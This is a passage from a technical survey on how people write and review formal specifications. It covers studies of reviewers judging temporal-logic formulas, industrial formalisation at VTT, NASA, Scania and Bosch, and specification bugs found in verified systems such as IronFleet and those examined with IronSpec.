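Signal temporal logic (STL) is a common choice for robots. Its basic statements compare a measurement with a threshold, and its temporal operators carry intervals. G[a,b] φ is true at time t if φ is true at every time from t + a to t + b, and F[a,b] φ is true if φ is true at some time in that range. With distances in metres and times in seconds, the rule about the person and the machine could become

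G(distance < 1.5 → F[0,0.5](speed < 0.01)).

With the operator F[0,0.5], the specification requires the machine to be practically still at some moment within half a second whenever somebody is closer than 1.5 metres. G(person → F stop) sets no such deadline. But the machine may move in bursts of just under half a second while the person stands next to it, as long as it pauses between them. Replacing F[0,0.5] with G[0.5,2.5] prevents this, because the machine must then stay still from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds after any moment when somebody is that close.

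### Capture the flag

In *STL* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann of MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested how well people judge such specifications. They recruited 62 adults, some from a pool of volunteers from the general public and others by emailing formal-methods research groups. The test used a game in which a blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never move. Participants saw a starting map and an STL specification of blue's movements, and judged whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. Each participant judged 30 of 60 cases. They could answer that the specification was valid, invalid because blue could lose, or invalid because no plan could satisfy it.

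The last option settles an ambiguity in the researchers' definition, under which a specification is valid if "any and all motion plans satisfying it result in a blue win". A specification that no plan satisfies meets this definition vacuously, but it is invalid in the answer key.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing answers at random would give 33%. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so somebody who answered "valid" every time would average 50%, more than the typical participant, without rejecting a single dangerous specification. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well people review. Accuracy is also lower when participants reject a dangerous specification for the wrong reason, although in practice the rejection is what matters.

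### Why reviewers approve too much

Participants were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but the reverse was true for specifications that allowed blue to lose. Both differences were large (Cohen's d of 0.82 and −1.12). The contrast between these results shows a bias, which Siu and colleagues call an affirmation bias. The second result alone wouldn't show one, because random answers among three options would also be wrong more often than right.

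They suspect that people look for one winning plan and stop when they find it, although a specification should be approved only if every plan it allows wins. Suppose the robot starts at home and the specification is F[0,20](at flag) ∧ F[0,30](at home). People can easily picture the robot fetching the flag within 20 steps and returning within 30, which wins the game. But the robot is already at home at step 0, which satisfies the second half, so the specification also allows it to walk to the flag and stay there, or to walk into a red player on the way.

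Bias in this direction is dangerous because a reviewer who wrongly approves a weak specification may be the last check before the proof.

Siu and colleagues also reanalysed the answers that Greenman and colleagues collected on whether single traces satisfy LTL formulas. Those participants did much better overall, but in one of the three rounds they were not right significantly more often than wrong about traces that violate the formula.

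### Experience, confidence and presentation

Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the correlation was weak (ρ = 0.28). The 13 who rated their familiarity at 4 or 5 out of 5 were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. A project therefore can't rely on an expert's confidence to decide which judgements to recheck.

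Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the text, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy, so difficulty with the symbols cannot fully explain the low scores. Longer or more deeply nested specifications did not lead to significantly more errors either, but all the specifications were short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

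Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people can interpret formal specifications. Three cited social-science research in support, and none had tested the claim on people other than the authors. Siu and colleagues also quote a formula of the kind that programs in this field learn from data. Even translated into English, the formula does not show whether the system is safe. It means that if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, then v_y must be at least 3.31 from 473 to 490, and otherwise y must fall below 10.54 at some time from 473 to 491.

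### Objections to the experiment

Siu and colleagues decline to apply their figures to real robots. The game is artificial, most participants were new to formal methods, and their training consisted of instructions and practice questions. Real reviewers know their system, may spend hours on one requirement and can discuss it with colleagues. Reviewers also have more to lose from a mistake. The participants received a small payment for each correct answer and faced no penalty for approving a dangerous specification.

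In other ways the task was easier than real review. The winning conditions were explicit and fitted into a few sentences, while a safety engineer may not have decided exactly what counts as safe. A computer could have done the task by checking whether every plan that satisfies the specification also satisfies the winning conditions. People need to judge a specification themselves when nobody has managed to write down the conditions for safety, and the game stands in for that situation.

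Participants also had no tool for trying out examples. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, addressed this objection. Its 55 participants each judged ten specifications in a similar game, answering only "valid" or "invalid". One group answered without any extra steps. The other two groups had to draw example runs first. They needed three winning runs that satisfied the specification to answer "valid", or one losing run to answer "invalid". For one of these two groups, a program rejected any run that broke the specification.

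| Group | Mean accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| No examples required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Examples, no checking | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Examples, checked by a program | 67% | 40 minutes |

These figures exclude people who showed signs of giving up. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, although drawing examples roughly doubled the time people spent. The overall accuracy of 65% is not clearly better than the earlier 45%, because guessing would now be right 50% of the time instead of 33%. The affirmation bias did not clearly recur, since whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on accuracy.

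When nobody checked the runs that participants drew, 34% broke the specification. But for invalid specifications, people who gave the wrong answer were more likely to have drawn runs that satisfied the specification. They had found winning runs but missed the losing ones. One participant used a better strategy: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged."

Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could look for such cases by showing reviewers runs that only just satisfy the formula. This is possible with STL because it can be used to calculate the margin by which a run satisfies the formula, as well as whether it does. If the distance must always exceed 1 metre and its lowest value is 1.1 metres, the margin is 0.1 metres. However, the margin covers only what the formula mentions, so if the formula omits the red players, a run in which the robot collides with one can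 still have a large margin.

Even these researchers got an STL definition wrong, swapping the two sides of "until" in their appendix. Under their definition, stop U[0,60] reset would require reset to hold until the machine stops. The error did not affect the results because their specifications did not use "until".

### Trained readers and the Z notation

Neither STL experiment had many experts, but older studies tested people who had learned Z, a notation that uses set theory and logic to describe a system's state and the operations that change it. *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, by Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, reports four experiments with 120 academic staff, students and professionals who all knew some Z and had training in logic.

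In the experiment on conditional rules, participants saw a rule and a fact and chose what followed. One rule was that if the cooler temperature exceeds a maximum, the reactor status is not "OK". If the status is not "OK", nothing follows about the temperature, because the status could have another cause. Participants answered 90% of such questions correctly when the material was realistic and 79% when it was about colours and shapes.

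Participants did worst when a rule's condition was false, answering 73% correctly. On some questions, up to 30% denied the antecedent, a fallacy that Henkel and colleagues also found among readers of HanforPL.

Vinter and colleagues point out that when many people make the same error, a team may overlook it in peer review. In their pilot study, every participant made the same mistake when translating one simple piece of Z into English.

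Rewriting a rule in an equivalent form can help people reason about it correctly. Suppose a rule requires the report to be "miss" whenever a missile is off target, and a reader has to work out what a "hit" report implies. The statistical model that Vinter and colleagues fitted to their data predicts that a novice would fail about 21% of the time. If the rule instead requires the missile to be on target whenever the report is "hit", the predicted figure is about 3%. These predictions are rough, since the model accounts for only 18% of the variation in answers.

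In *Formal Specification Comprehension*, Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) tested 25 students near the end of a course on Z. The students answered 89% of questions about symbols correctly and 79% of those about implications, falling to 66% when one implication was inside another. They did worst, at 63%, on operations that left some situations uncovered, the kind of gap a safety reviewer needs to spot. One example was an operation for adding an item, whose precondition did not cover every case.

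Scores for Z are much higher than those for STL, but the Z questions were about what a specification means or implies. Nobody had to decide whether a specification was good enough for a purpose. The higher scores therefore do not show that trained people would have done well at capture the flag.

### Explained counterexamples at Bosch

A model checker can help reviewers by producing a counterexample (a run that violates a formula), but engineers may struggle to understand it. Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) surveyed 41 automotive engineers at Bosch for *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*. About 73% found it at least slightly hard to identify inconsistent specifications. One safety engineer wrote of LTL formulas and similar notations, "Often you just think you understood correctly what they mean".

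In an experiment, thirteen engineers with some knowledge of formal methods then looked for requirements on a system's parts that failed to guarantee a requirement on the whole system. For an airbag system, they saw the model checker's raw output, in which the researchers had highlighted the inconsistent specifications. For a power steering system, they saw an explanation that described the conflicting requirements in restricted English, marked the faulty state and gave the value expected in that state.

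| Task | Raw output | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the inconsistent components | 8 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Identified all the inconsistent specifications | 4 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Proposed a correct fix | 4 of 13 | 9 of 13 |

The explanation named the conflicting specifications, so participants could partly copy the answer to the second task from it. Their fixes are better evidence that they understood the problem. But there was no control group, and everybody saw the explanation second, after practising on the airbag. However, more participants found the steering system difficult (7, compared with 2 for the airbag), which would have made it harder to improve.

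Counterexamples with explanations can help engineers understand a failed check, but a formula that is too weak usually produces no counterexample. A specification can also be consistent without expressing what was intended. One of the surveyed safety engineers remarked about incorrect requirements that "there is no benefit from making your (flawed) specification consistent".

### Newer evidence and a different kind of review

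People also approve too much in ordinary programming. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with assertions written by language models. An assertion is a condition that the program checks as it runs, and these assertions checked the function's result. Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, no better than guessing, and were equally confident about both kinds. Experience did not predict accuracy. Explanations in English did not help overall, and those that left out part of the assertion made people more confident than they were with no explanation.

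At these rates, review would improve a set of assertions only slightly. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 assertions are incorrect. The programmers would approve 51 of those and 666 of the 900 correct ones, so the share of incorrect assertions would fall from 10% to about 7%. They would also reject 234 correct ones.

The study called an assertion "incorrect" if it rejected a correct result. These assertions were therefore too strong, and testing would probably expose many of them. The "correct" assertions could still be too weak. One of them, for a function that returns the common elements of two lists, accepts an empty list for any inputs, like the specification that Lahiri's expert reviewers passed. Of the participants who saw it, 92% called it correct, which was the right answer under the study's definition. Participants also rated how completely each assertion captured the function's behaviour,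 but among the correct assertions these ratings correlated only weakly with the number of bugs the assertion could catch (ρ = 0.18).

Reviewers might do better judging example runs than formulas. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a program keeps a large set of candidate formulas and shows the user a run that some of them allow and others forbid. The user says whether the run is acceptable. For a delivery robot, if the user accepts {pickup}, {deliver} and rejects {pickup, deliver}, the program rules out every formula that forbids the first run or allows the second. It then looks for another run that separates the remaining candidates.

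This approach avoids the main difficulty in capture the flag, because the software finds the awkward cases and the user judges them one at a time. But it depends on the user knowing the right answer for each run. Each answer eliminates every candidate formula that conflicts with it, so carelessly marking a single run "acceptable" can eliminate the formula that matches the requirement.

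## Formalising requirements in industry

On most industrial projects, engineers who know the system write the requirements, and specialists in formal methods write the formulas. A specialist is less likely than a beginner to leave out an "always" operator, but has to work out what the engineers meant. People discover errors when a tool returns a surprising result or when the specialist asks an engineer about an unclear sentence.

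### Hardware formulas that pass too easily

Some errors show up as formulas that pass vacuously, that is, for a trivial reason. Beer, Ben-David and colleagues at IBM's laboratory in Haifa described a check for this in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997). In their experience, about 20% of formulas were trivially true in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They wrote that this always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment (the model of whatever the chip is connected to).

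Suppose a model checker reports that a design satisfies G(request → F grant). The vacuity check replaces "grant" with "false", which gives G(request → F false), equivalent to G ¬request. If the design also satisfies this new formula, it satisfied the original only because no request ever occurs. Somebody may have forgotten to make the environment send requests. If the design violates the new formula, the model checker returns a run that contains a request. That run must also contain the grant, since the design satisfies the original formula, and an engineer can inspect it to see whether this is the behaviour they wanted.

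The 20% figure summarises experience and is not the share of formulas that were wrong. A correct formula passes vacuously if the environment is faulty. A wrong formula can also pass non-vacuously, for example if the engineer wanted the grant within three clock cycles but the formula sets no deadline. Ben-David later qualified the claim that vacuity always reveals a real problem, writing with Kupferman in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users find many vacuity results highly informative but regard others as meaningless.

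### Nuclear control systems in Finland

VTT, a Finnish research centre, has applied model checking to the control systems of nuclear plants since 2008. Pakonen, Tahvonen and colleagues (2017), in *Practical applications of model checking in the Finnish nuclear industry*, report that VTT's experts took requirements from supplier and plant operator documents and translated them into temporal logic. The biggest practical difficulty was that the requirements were not always well defined. When a plant replaces an old analogue system, the original requirements may exist only as logic diagrams. Those requirements also don't cover issues specific to digital systems, such as what to do when a signal is invalid, so somebody has to decide these before writing a formula.

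In *User-friendly formal specification languages* (2016), Pakonen, Pang and colleagues collected 1,079 properties that two analysts had written for four clients between 2014 and 2016. Each analyst had about eight years of practical experience. They wrote 943 of the properties in LTL and nearly all the others in PSL, an industrial language that extends LTL with a compact notation for sequences of states. All but five of the LTL formulas contain G, the operator that beginners most often leave out, and only eight contain U. Two-thirds of all the properties consist of a G in front of a condition on a single state, such as G(actuation → criterion), which allows a safety function to operate only while the criterion for starting it holds.

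The simplest formulas were not the best at finding faults. *Model-checking I&C logics* (Pakonen, 2021) lists the forms of the formulas that revealed 66 confirmed design issues in VTT's nuclear projects up to 2020. In the table, O q ("once") means that q is true now or was true earlier.

| Form of the property | Share of the 1,079 properties | Share of the 66 issues revealed |
|---|---|---|
| G(p → q) | 59.9% | 20% |
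| G((p ∧ X q) → X r) | 5.9% | 15% |
| G ¬p | 2.1% | 12% |
| A given sequence never occurs (PSL) | 2.0% | 12% |
| G(p → O q) | 1.9% | 8% |

The two sets cover different periods, and several formulas might have revealed the same issue. Still, analysts who wrote only conditions on single states would probably have missed many of the issues, because 20 of the 66 depended on the timing of events to within milliseconds.

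The form with O is useful for ruling out spurious actuation, in which a safety function starts without cause. But once the criterion has held, G(actuation → O criterion) allows actuation at any later time. For example, it accepts {criterion}, { }, { }, {actuation}, ….

PSL has no O operator, so Pakonen, Pang and colleagues offer !(!q until (p & !q)) as an equivalent of G(p → O q). They seem to have confused PSL's weak until, written "until", with its strong until, written "until!". If neither p nor q ever happens, G(p → O q) holds, but the weak until is also true, so its negation is false. A checker using this formula would therefore report a violation in a plant where nothing ever goes wrong and the safety function never starts. The formula is correct with "until!". The published version appears as an aside, and there is no sign that the analysts used it on a project.

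Another published formula is probably too weak. Pakonen's *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking* describes a control logic that should allow only one of three redundant subsystems to be out of service at a time. The requirement reads "The redundant subsystems shall not be inhibited at the same time." With shortened names, the formula is G ¬(out1 ∧ out2 ∧ out3 ∧ one), where "one" is a further signal in the logic. The formula rejects only states in which all three subsystems are out of service, so it accepts states in which two are out. The model checker still found a violation, which exposed a real fault, but a passing check would not have shown that the logic worked. The analysts may have covered pairs of subsystems with other formulas.

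A third example shows how much a translator has to decide. An operator must be able to reset a control value to "low" once the temperature has returned to normal. Pakonen gives one possible formula, here with shorter names:

G((active ∧ high ∧ ¬reset ∧ X(normal ∧ reset)) → X low)

The formula covers only an operator who presses reset when the temperature is already normal. If the operator is holding the button down as the temperature becomes normal, the formula allows the value to stay high. Model checking showed that pressing reset while the temperature was still high could disable the reset for later, a case the English sentence doesn't mention.

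Pakonen notes that a check can fail because the design has a fault or because the analyst made a mistake in the model or the formula. VTT publishes totals for the issues it found in its clients' designs, but not for its analysts' mistakes. *Practical solutions for the model-checking of fault-tolerant instrumentation and control system logics* (2025) gives the latest total, over a hundred issues in nuclear and rail projects. An earlier list of issues found up to 2016 includes two incorrect requirements, one of them on timing. Even a log of every failed check would not give an error rate for the formulas, because the analysts wrote some formulas only to explore how a model behaves.

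### Restricted English in aerospace

NASA's tool FRET is meant to let engineers write formal requirements themselves in FRETISH, a restricted form of English. A FRETISH sentence names a component and the response it "shall" satisfy, and may add a mode of operation, a condition and a timing. FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic and explains its meaning in words and a diagram, so the writer can compare that meaning with what they intended.

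In practice, specialists have often done the writing. Lockheed Martin released ten models of control systems, with requirements in English, as challenge problems for verification tools. In *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenge Problems* (2020), Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues wrote the requirements in FRETISH and checked them against the models. One of them says that exceeding the sensor limits shall "latch" an automatic pull-up manoeuvre if the pilot is not in control and the system is working. One FRETISH version of it amounts to

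G((limits ∧ ¬standby ∧ ¬failure ∧ supported) → pullup).

In engineering, a latched signal normally stays on after its cause has gone. The formula requires the pull-up only while the limits are exceeded, so it accepts the sequence {limits, supported, pullup}, {supported}, …, where the pull-up ends in the next state. A formula for a real latch would need a release condition, which the English requirement does not include.

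Another requirement concerns an autopilot mode that holds the aircraft's roll angle. If the angle is below six degrees in either direction when the mode engages, the autopilot must set the target angle to zero. A translator who applied this to every state in which the mode is active, not just the first, would force the target to zero whenever the aircraft passed through level flight.

Only someone who knows the system can fill such gaps. In the aircraft-engine study *FRETting about Requirements*, researchers worked through the requirements with the industrial partner that had supplied them. Nobody could formalise the requirement that the controller meet its objectives "under sensor faults" without first deciding which readings count as faults.

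### Fitting truck requirements to templates

Engineers at the truck manufacturer Scania supplied 100 requirements from four of their working documents. Filipovikj, Nyberg and Rodriguez-Navas, in *Reassessing the Pattern-Based Approach for Formalizing Requirements in the Automotive Domain*, translated them into restricted-English templates based on Dwyer's. None of the translators had used the templates before, and they asked the responsible engineer when they could not tell which template applied. They expressed 70 of the requirements. Another 24 described data or configuration rather than behaviour, and the remaining six were too complex, ambiguous or incomplete.

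The 70% figure measures what the templates can express. Filipovikj and colleagues counted a requirement as a success if some template captured its meaning as they understood it. They warn that non-experts may find some templates hard to tell apart and choose one that does not match the writer's intention, and they leave that problem to later work.

Their own example of a hard choice contains an error that a vacuity check would catch. If the parking-brake signal has the status "Error" or "Not Available", the system must use the replacement value "Not Set". They found two templates that seemed to fit. With "Error" standing for both bad statuses, their formulas correspond to

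- G(brake = Error → F(brake = Not Set))
- G(brake = Error → G(brake = Not Set))

They point out that these formulas are not equivalent. Both also use one name, "brake", for the incoming signal and for the value that replaces it. In the second formula, G includes the present state, so a brake signal with the status "Error" would have to be "Not Set" at the same moment. That is impossible, so a system can satisfy the formula only if the error never occurs. The first formula can be satisfied, but it sets no deadline for using the replacement. With separate names, G(input = Error → output = Not Set) is closer to the English than either formula.

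The choice between the precedence and response templates also varied between studies. Filipovikj and colleagues used precedence most often, for 25 of the 70 requirements, and response for 11. In an earlier study at Bosch, response was more common than precedence. If the requirement is that a warning follows low fuel, the response template allows false alarms, while the precedence template allows a system that never gives the warning. Filipovikj and colleagues suspect that ambiguous sentences and differences in how well people understood the systems influenced the choice. They expect the verification phase to show which template is right, but a system that never gives the warning would pass a check against the precedence formula.

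### Five engineers use the templates

The researchers translated the requirements themselves in that study, so Filipovikj and Seceleanu gave the task to engineers in *Specifying Industrial System Requirements using Specification Patterns*. They asked five Scania employees, including a software architect, a requirements coach and a safety architect, to formalise six existing requirements for a fuel gauge. None of the five had used templates before. They received a short written tutorial, chose from five templates in a software tool, and could ask the researcher in the room for help. A formal-methods expert had prepared the answer key.

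The engineers matched the key in 27 of 30 cases (90%), far better than the students did with LTL. Three engineers made no errors, one made one and one made two. No known study comes closer to measuring how accurately domain experts formalise requirements. But the engineers had a small menu and an expert at hand, and they worked from requirements they had been given. With only five participants, the rate for engineers in general could be quite different.

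Both errors by the same engineer had the same cause. One requirement was that when the parking brake is off, the gauge must not show more fuel than the tank contains. The right template was "it is always the case that P holds", with the whole rule in place of P. The engineer instead chose "if P holds, then S eventually holds within T time units" and invented a value for T because the template had a blank for it. The resulting formula is too weak because it allows the gauge to show too much fuel almost all the time, as long as it is right at least once in every interval of length T.

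A formalisation can match the answer key and still leave some of the requirement's meaning unsettled. All five engineers matched the key on a requirement about two channels being enabled "for approximately 20ms", although none of the templates has a place for a tolerance.

The sixth requirement, which combines several conditions with a time limit, took the engineers between 10 and 18 minutes, more than the other five together. Only two of the five engineers agreed that they could easily select the right template. Filipovikj and Seceleanu conclude that the main challenge for engineers without training in formal methods is validating the behaviour they have specified.

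### Three sentences in EARS

The EARS sentence templates are less strict than FRETISH. They fix the order of the clauses and use keywords to mark what each clause describes: "when" for an event, "while" for a state, "if … then" for an unwanted situation and "where" for an optional feature. A requirement without any of these keywords always applies. The templates do not map to formulas, so a person still has to translate each requirement into one.

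In *An Empirical Investigation of Requirements Engineering and Testing Utilizing EARS Notation*, Ebrahimi Salari, Enoiu and colleagues (2025) asked ten people to use EARS templates to rewrite three requirements from a company's industrial libraries. Four were experienced engineers at an automation company and six were researchers or managers. All ten used the template without keywords for a rule about user accounts. For the rule that the software shall warn the user of malware, five used "when" and five used "if … then", with one person using both. The study had no answer key, so these differences can't be counted as errors. Participants mainly complained that the original requirements were incomplete. One asked what should happen if a device is not authorised, and what the safe state is.

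That question concerned the third requirement, "Only authorized devices are allowed to connect to the ICS network", where ICS means industrial control system. To derive tests, Ebrahimi Salari and colleagues chose a version in which the system shall grant access when the device is authorised. This changes a necessary condition into a sufficient one. As a formula, their version would be G(authorised → access), which allows every unauthorised device to connect as well. The original requires G(access → authorised). The researchers also tested an unauthorised device, so their tests covered the restriction missing from their version, but a proof that the system satisfied that version would not have covered it.

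At the next step, the researchers replaced the malware rule's words with signals from the program. The final version requires the program to set a signal called MalwareDetected, but it no longer mentions warning the user.

### Which defects come to light during formalisation

People who recommend formal methods often say that formalising requirements exposes defects in them. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Defect Detection Capabilities of Requirements Specification Languages*, Kamsties, von Knethen and colleagues tested this in 2001 with students at two German universities. Teams of two or three turned 42 English requirements for a Tamagotchi, an electronic toy pet, into a formal or semi-formal model. Each team used a different language and spent at least 100 hours on the task.

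The researchers had written the requirements themselves and knew of 57 defects in them: 38 ambiguities, 13 omissions and 6 conflicts. They also acted as the customer and answered questions. At the end they went through the defects with each team to see what had happened to each one. They could therefore compare the models with what they had meant by the requirements, which is possible in few studies.

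The teams in Kaiserslautern could ask the customer questions throughout. On average they reported 39% of the omissions but only 14% of the ambiguities. A modelling tool may expose a missing response because the model is incomplete without it. An ambiguous sentence leaves no such gap once the modeller has settled on one meaning. The final interviews showed that teams had often not noticed a second meaning.

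Most of these unnoticed choices were correct. The Kaiserslautern teams resolved 57% of the ambiguities correctly without asking anybody, but misinterpreted 20% in their models. These averages exclude one team whose model lacked detail and another that reported only the problems it could not solve itself. In Munich, where a tight schedule left no time for questions, the teams misinterpreted 37%. Misinterpretation was less common for omissions, at 4% in Kaiserslautern and 13% in Munich.

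The difference between the two sites is weak evidence that access to the customer helps. Kamsties and colleagues call the difference statistically significant but report a p-value of 0.495, probably a misprint for 0.0495. With three teams at each site, an exact two-sided version of their test cannot give a p-value below 0.1, however clear the difference. The sites also used different languages, which could also explain the difference.

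The rates of 20% and 37% apply only to sentences known to be ambiguous, in a document with almost as many ambiguities as requirements, so they are not error rates for requirements in general. The researchers did not look for errors that the students introduced into clear sentences. They also found some of the ambiguities only because students asked about them, so they could have missed a sentence that everybody misread in the same way.

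Kamsties and colleagues recommend inspecting the English requirements for ambiguities before formalising them, and involving customers during formalisation. Customers are reluctant to read formal models afterwards, and simulating a model can reveal misinterpretations but cannot rule them out.

### Why these projects yield no error rate

The published results mostly count something other than wrong formulas.

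| Project | Who wrote the requirements | Who wrote the formal version | What the results count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish nuclear plants | Suppliers and operators | VTT specialists | Issues in the clients' designs |
| Scania, 100 requirements | Engineers | Researchers | Requirements that fit a template |
| Scania, fuel gauge | Taken from an existing system | Five engineers, with help available | Matches with an expert's answer key |
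| EARS | Taken from a company's libraries | Four engineers and six others | Templates chosen |
| Toy pet | Researchers | Students | What became of known defects |

Industrial projects have no set of formulas known to be correct against which to check their own. To make one, a second specialist would have to formalise the same requirements independently, and the people who wrote the requirements would have to settle every difference. The projects use their formulas to find faults in a design. When an analyst finds that a violation comes from an error in the formula, they correct the formula and run the check again, and the error does not appear in the published results. Formulas that are too weak are seldom corrected, because a design can pass the check while violating the requirement.

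When specialists write the formulas, it is also hard to tell what domain experts would get wrong. A mistake may come from the engineer's sentence, the specialist's reading of it or the way the specialist expressed it in logic, and the final formula does not show which. Conversations with the engineers clear up some misreadings before they reach a formula, so errors in the finished formulas understate how often people misunderstood each other.

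*Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime* analyses 588 defects reported during four and a half years of one automotive project at Bosch, which shows that a project can keep such a record. The defects were in the requirements, not in formulas. To calculate an error rate for formulas, a project would have to save the first version of each formula, log the reason for every change and check the unchanged formulas against their authors' intent.

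## Specification bugs in verified software and in benchmarks

Industrial projects seldom publish their faulty formulas, but some research groups and companies publish complete specifications and proofs, so outsiders can audit the specifications. Specialists wrote these specifications and, in most cases, had already proved a program correct against them. Most of the specifications describe programs rather than traces. A precondition states what a program may assume about its input, and a postcondition states what must be true of its output. A bad program can pass verification if the postcondition is too weak, or if the precondition is so strong that the program has to work in too few cases.

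### Three verified distributed systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi make a group of servers behave like a single reliable one, and Chapar stores data on several servers. The researchers found 16 bugs: two in specifications, three in the verification tools and 11 in the code that connects the verified parts to the network and the disk.

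An IronFleet client resends its request if it gets no reply, and the network can also duplicate messages. The server should recognise repeats and carry out each request only once, which is called an exactly-once guarantee. IronFleet's program did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that the program no longer recognised duplicates, and it still passed verification. They also proved that the specification allowed a single operation on a counter to leave it at any value.

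The developers confirmed that the guarantee was missing but denied that this was a bug. They said they had known about it and that the application using IronFleet could remove duplicates itself. If they meant to leave the guarantee out, the specification matched their intent but not what users expect. Fonseca and colleagues count the omission as a bug because applications generally rely on such a library for this guarantee. The developers responded by noting in a source code comment that the specification does not cover the guarantee.

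The other specification bug was in an example program for Chapar. In the program, one user uploads a photo and then posts a message about it, and anyone who sees the message should also be able to see the photo. The check for this ran only if the message read "Uploaded" and reported a fault only if the message was empty, so it could never fail. It should have tested whether the photo was missing.

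Neither bug made the existing programs misbehave, and the researchers found no mistakes in how the systems implemented their protocols. Bug reports for four unverified systems listed 12 such mistakes in one year, although that search used different methods. Fonseca and colleagues explain that a verified component can fail only if the program has a bug and another bug in the specification or the verifier hides it. Their seven-line change introduced the program bug needed for such a failure.

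The count of two includes only bugs in the top-level specifications. All 11 bugs in the connecting code arose because that code did not behave as the proofs assumed. For example, Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but the program sent its messages by UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate them. The proof was valid but relied on a false assumption, as in the sliding car example.

### From intent to repair with IronSpec

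*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) adapted software testing methods to specifications and applied them to 14 specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Eight were small examples with deliberate bugs, and six came from real verified systems.

One of the small examples is a sorting program. The author wants it to take a list of integers and return them in ascending order. A newcomer might write only this postcondition:

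for every i with 0 ≤ i < |out| − 1: out[i] ≤ out[i+1]

A specification for a sorting program is too weak if it only requires each number in the output to be no larger than the next one. It doesn't relate the output to the input, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

IronSpec's automatic sanity check detects this by checking which inputs and outputs the postconditions mention. It raises a high-severity warning if the postconditions omit the whole input or leave the whole output unconstrained, and a lower-severity warning if they omit only part of the input or output. The check doesn't require a program or a proof.

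To confirm the bug, a tester writes a spec-testing proof, which is a small theorem about particular values. For the input [42, 1, 500], the tester picks the bad output [42, 500] and uses the verifier to try to prove that the postcondition rejects it. The proof fails, but this doesn't confirm the bug, because the verifier may just need more help. The tester then tries to prove the opposite, that the postcondition accepts the bad output. This proof succeeds, which confirms the bug.

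Adding a second postcondition, multiset(in) = multiset(out), fixes the specification. It requires each number to appear as many times in the output as in the input, so [42, 500] now fails because the 1 is missing. The postcondition in = out would be too strong, since only an already sorted input could satisfy it.

The remaining method, mutation testing, needs a program with a finished proof. IronSpec changes one operator in the specification, such as ≤ to <. It discards the changed specification if that is vacuous or no stricter than the original, and otherwise runs the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the program also meets the stricter specification, and a person has to decide whether the original should have been that strict.

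Mutation testing missed the bug in the sorting specification when the program sorted correctly. Goldweber and colleagues attribute this to extra conditions in the program's proof, but even without them, changing one operator could not have added the missing condition about the input. When the program was incorrect, one mutation survived.

One can also alter the program instead of the specification. If the altered program still passes, the specification may be too weak. *MutDafny* (2025) evaluated this approach on 118,458 pairs of original and altered programs. Fonseca and colleagues had built a similar tool that disables code at random, and it rediscovered IronFleet's missing guarantee after an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on the function. Goldweber and colleagues prefer to alter specifications because they are smaller than programs and a verifier can often determine automatically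 which of two specifications is stricter.

### Ten bugs in six real systems

Goldweber and colleagues found ten bugs, with at least one in each of the six real systems, and the systems' developers confirmed them all.

| System | Bugs | First clue | A problem they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueSat, a logic solver | 2 | Sanity check | A constructor could ignore its input |
| Eth2.0, a specification of Ethereum | 1 | Sanity check | The postconditions covered only some fields of the output |
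| Amazon's encryption toolkit | 2 | Sanity check | Encryption could return a single zero byte for any input |
| QBFT, a blockchain protocol | 3 | Spec-testing proofs | The modelled attacker had the wrong powers |
| DVT, a protocol for Ethereum validators | 1 | Mutation | The modelled attacker's messages were too loosely defined |
| daisy-nfsd, a file server | 1 | Mutation | The server could answer every request with an error |

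The five bugs found by the sanity check were in the specifications, and the programs themselves appeared to be correct. To demonstrate the bugs, the researchers wrote incorrect programs that passed verification. In the encryption toolkit, for example, a decryption routine that returned one zero byte for every input would have passed. In four of the five cases, the output had many fields and the postconditions covered only some of them.

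The QBFT bugs were harder to see because two of them cancelled out, so the safety proof succeeded. QBFT lets computers agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some of them are malicious. Its safety theorem covers only the attacks allowed by its model of a malicious computer. Computers approve a block with signatures called commit seals. In the model, an attacker could copy seals from only some kinds of message, although a real attacker could copy them from any. When Goldweber and colleagues removed this limit, the proof failed because of a second error, which let the attacker send honest computers' seals without ever having received them. Cryptography is supposed to prevent this.

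Mutation testing also produced false alarms. Goldweber and colleagues report that 13 of 61 surviving mutations pointed to weaknesses that the developers had intended. All 13 were among the 25 that survived in the real systems, a false-alarm rate of 52% there. Three more pointed to parts of a specification that nothing else used. The researchers say they diagnosed the false alarms quickly. They were confident of the bug in daisy-nfsd, which its developers already knew about, within one to two hours of opening the code.

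### Amazon's proofs of a C library

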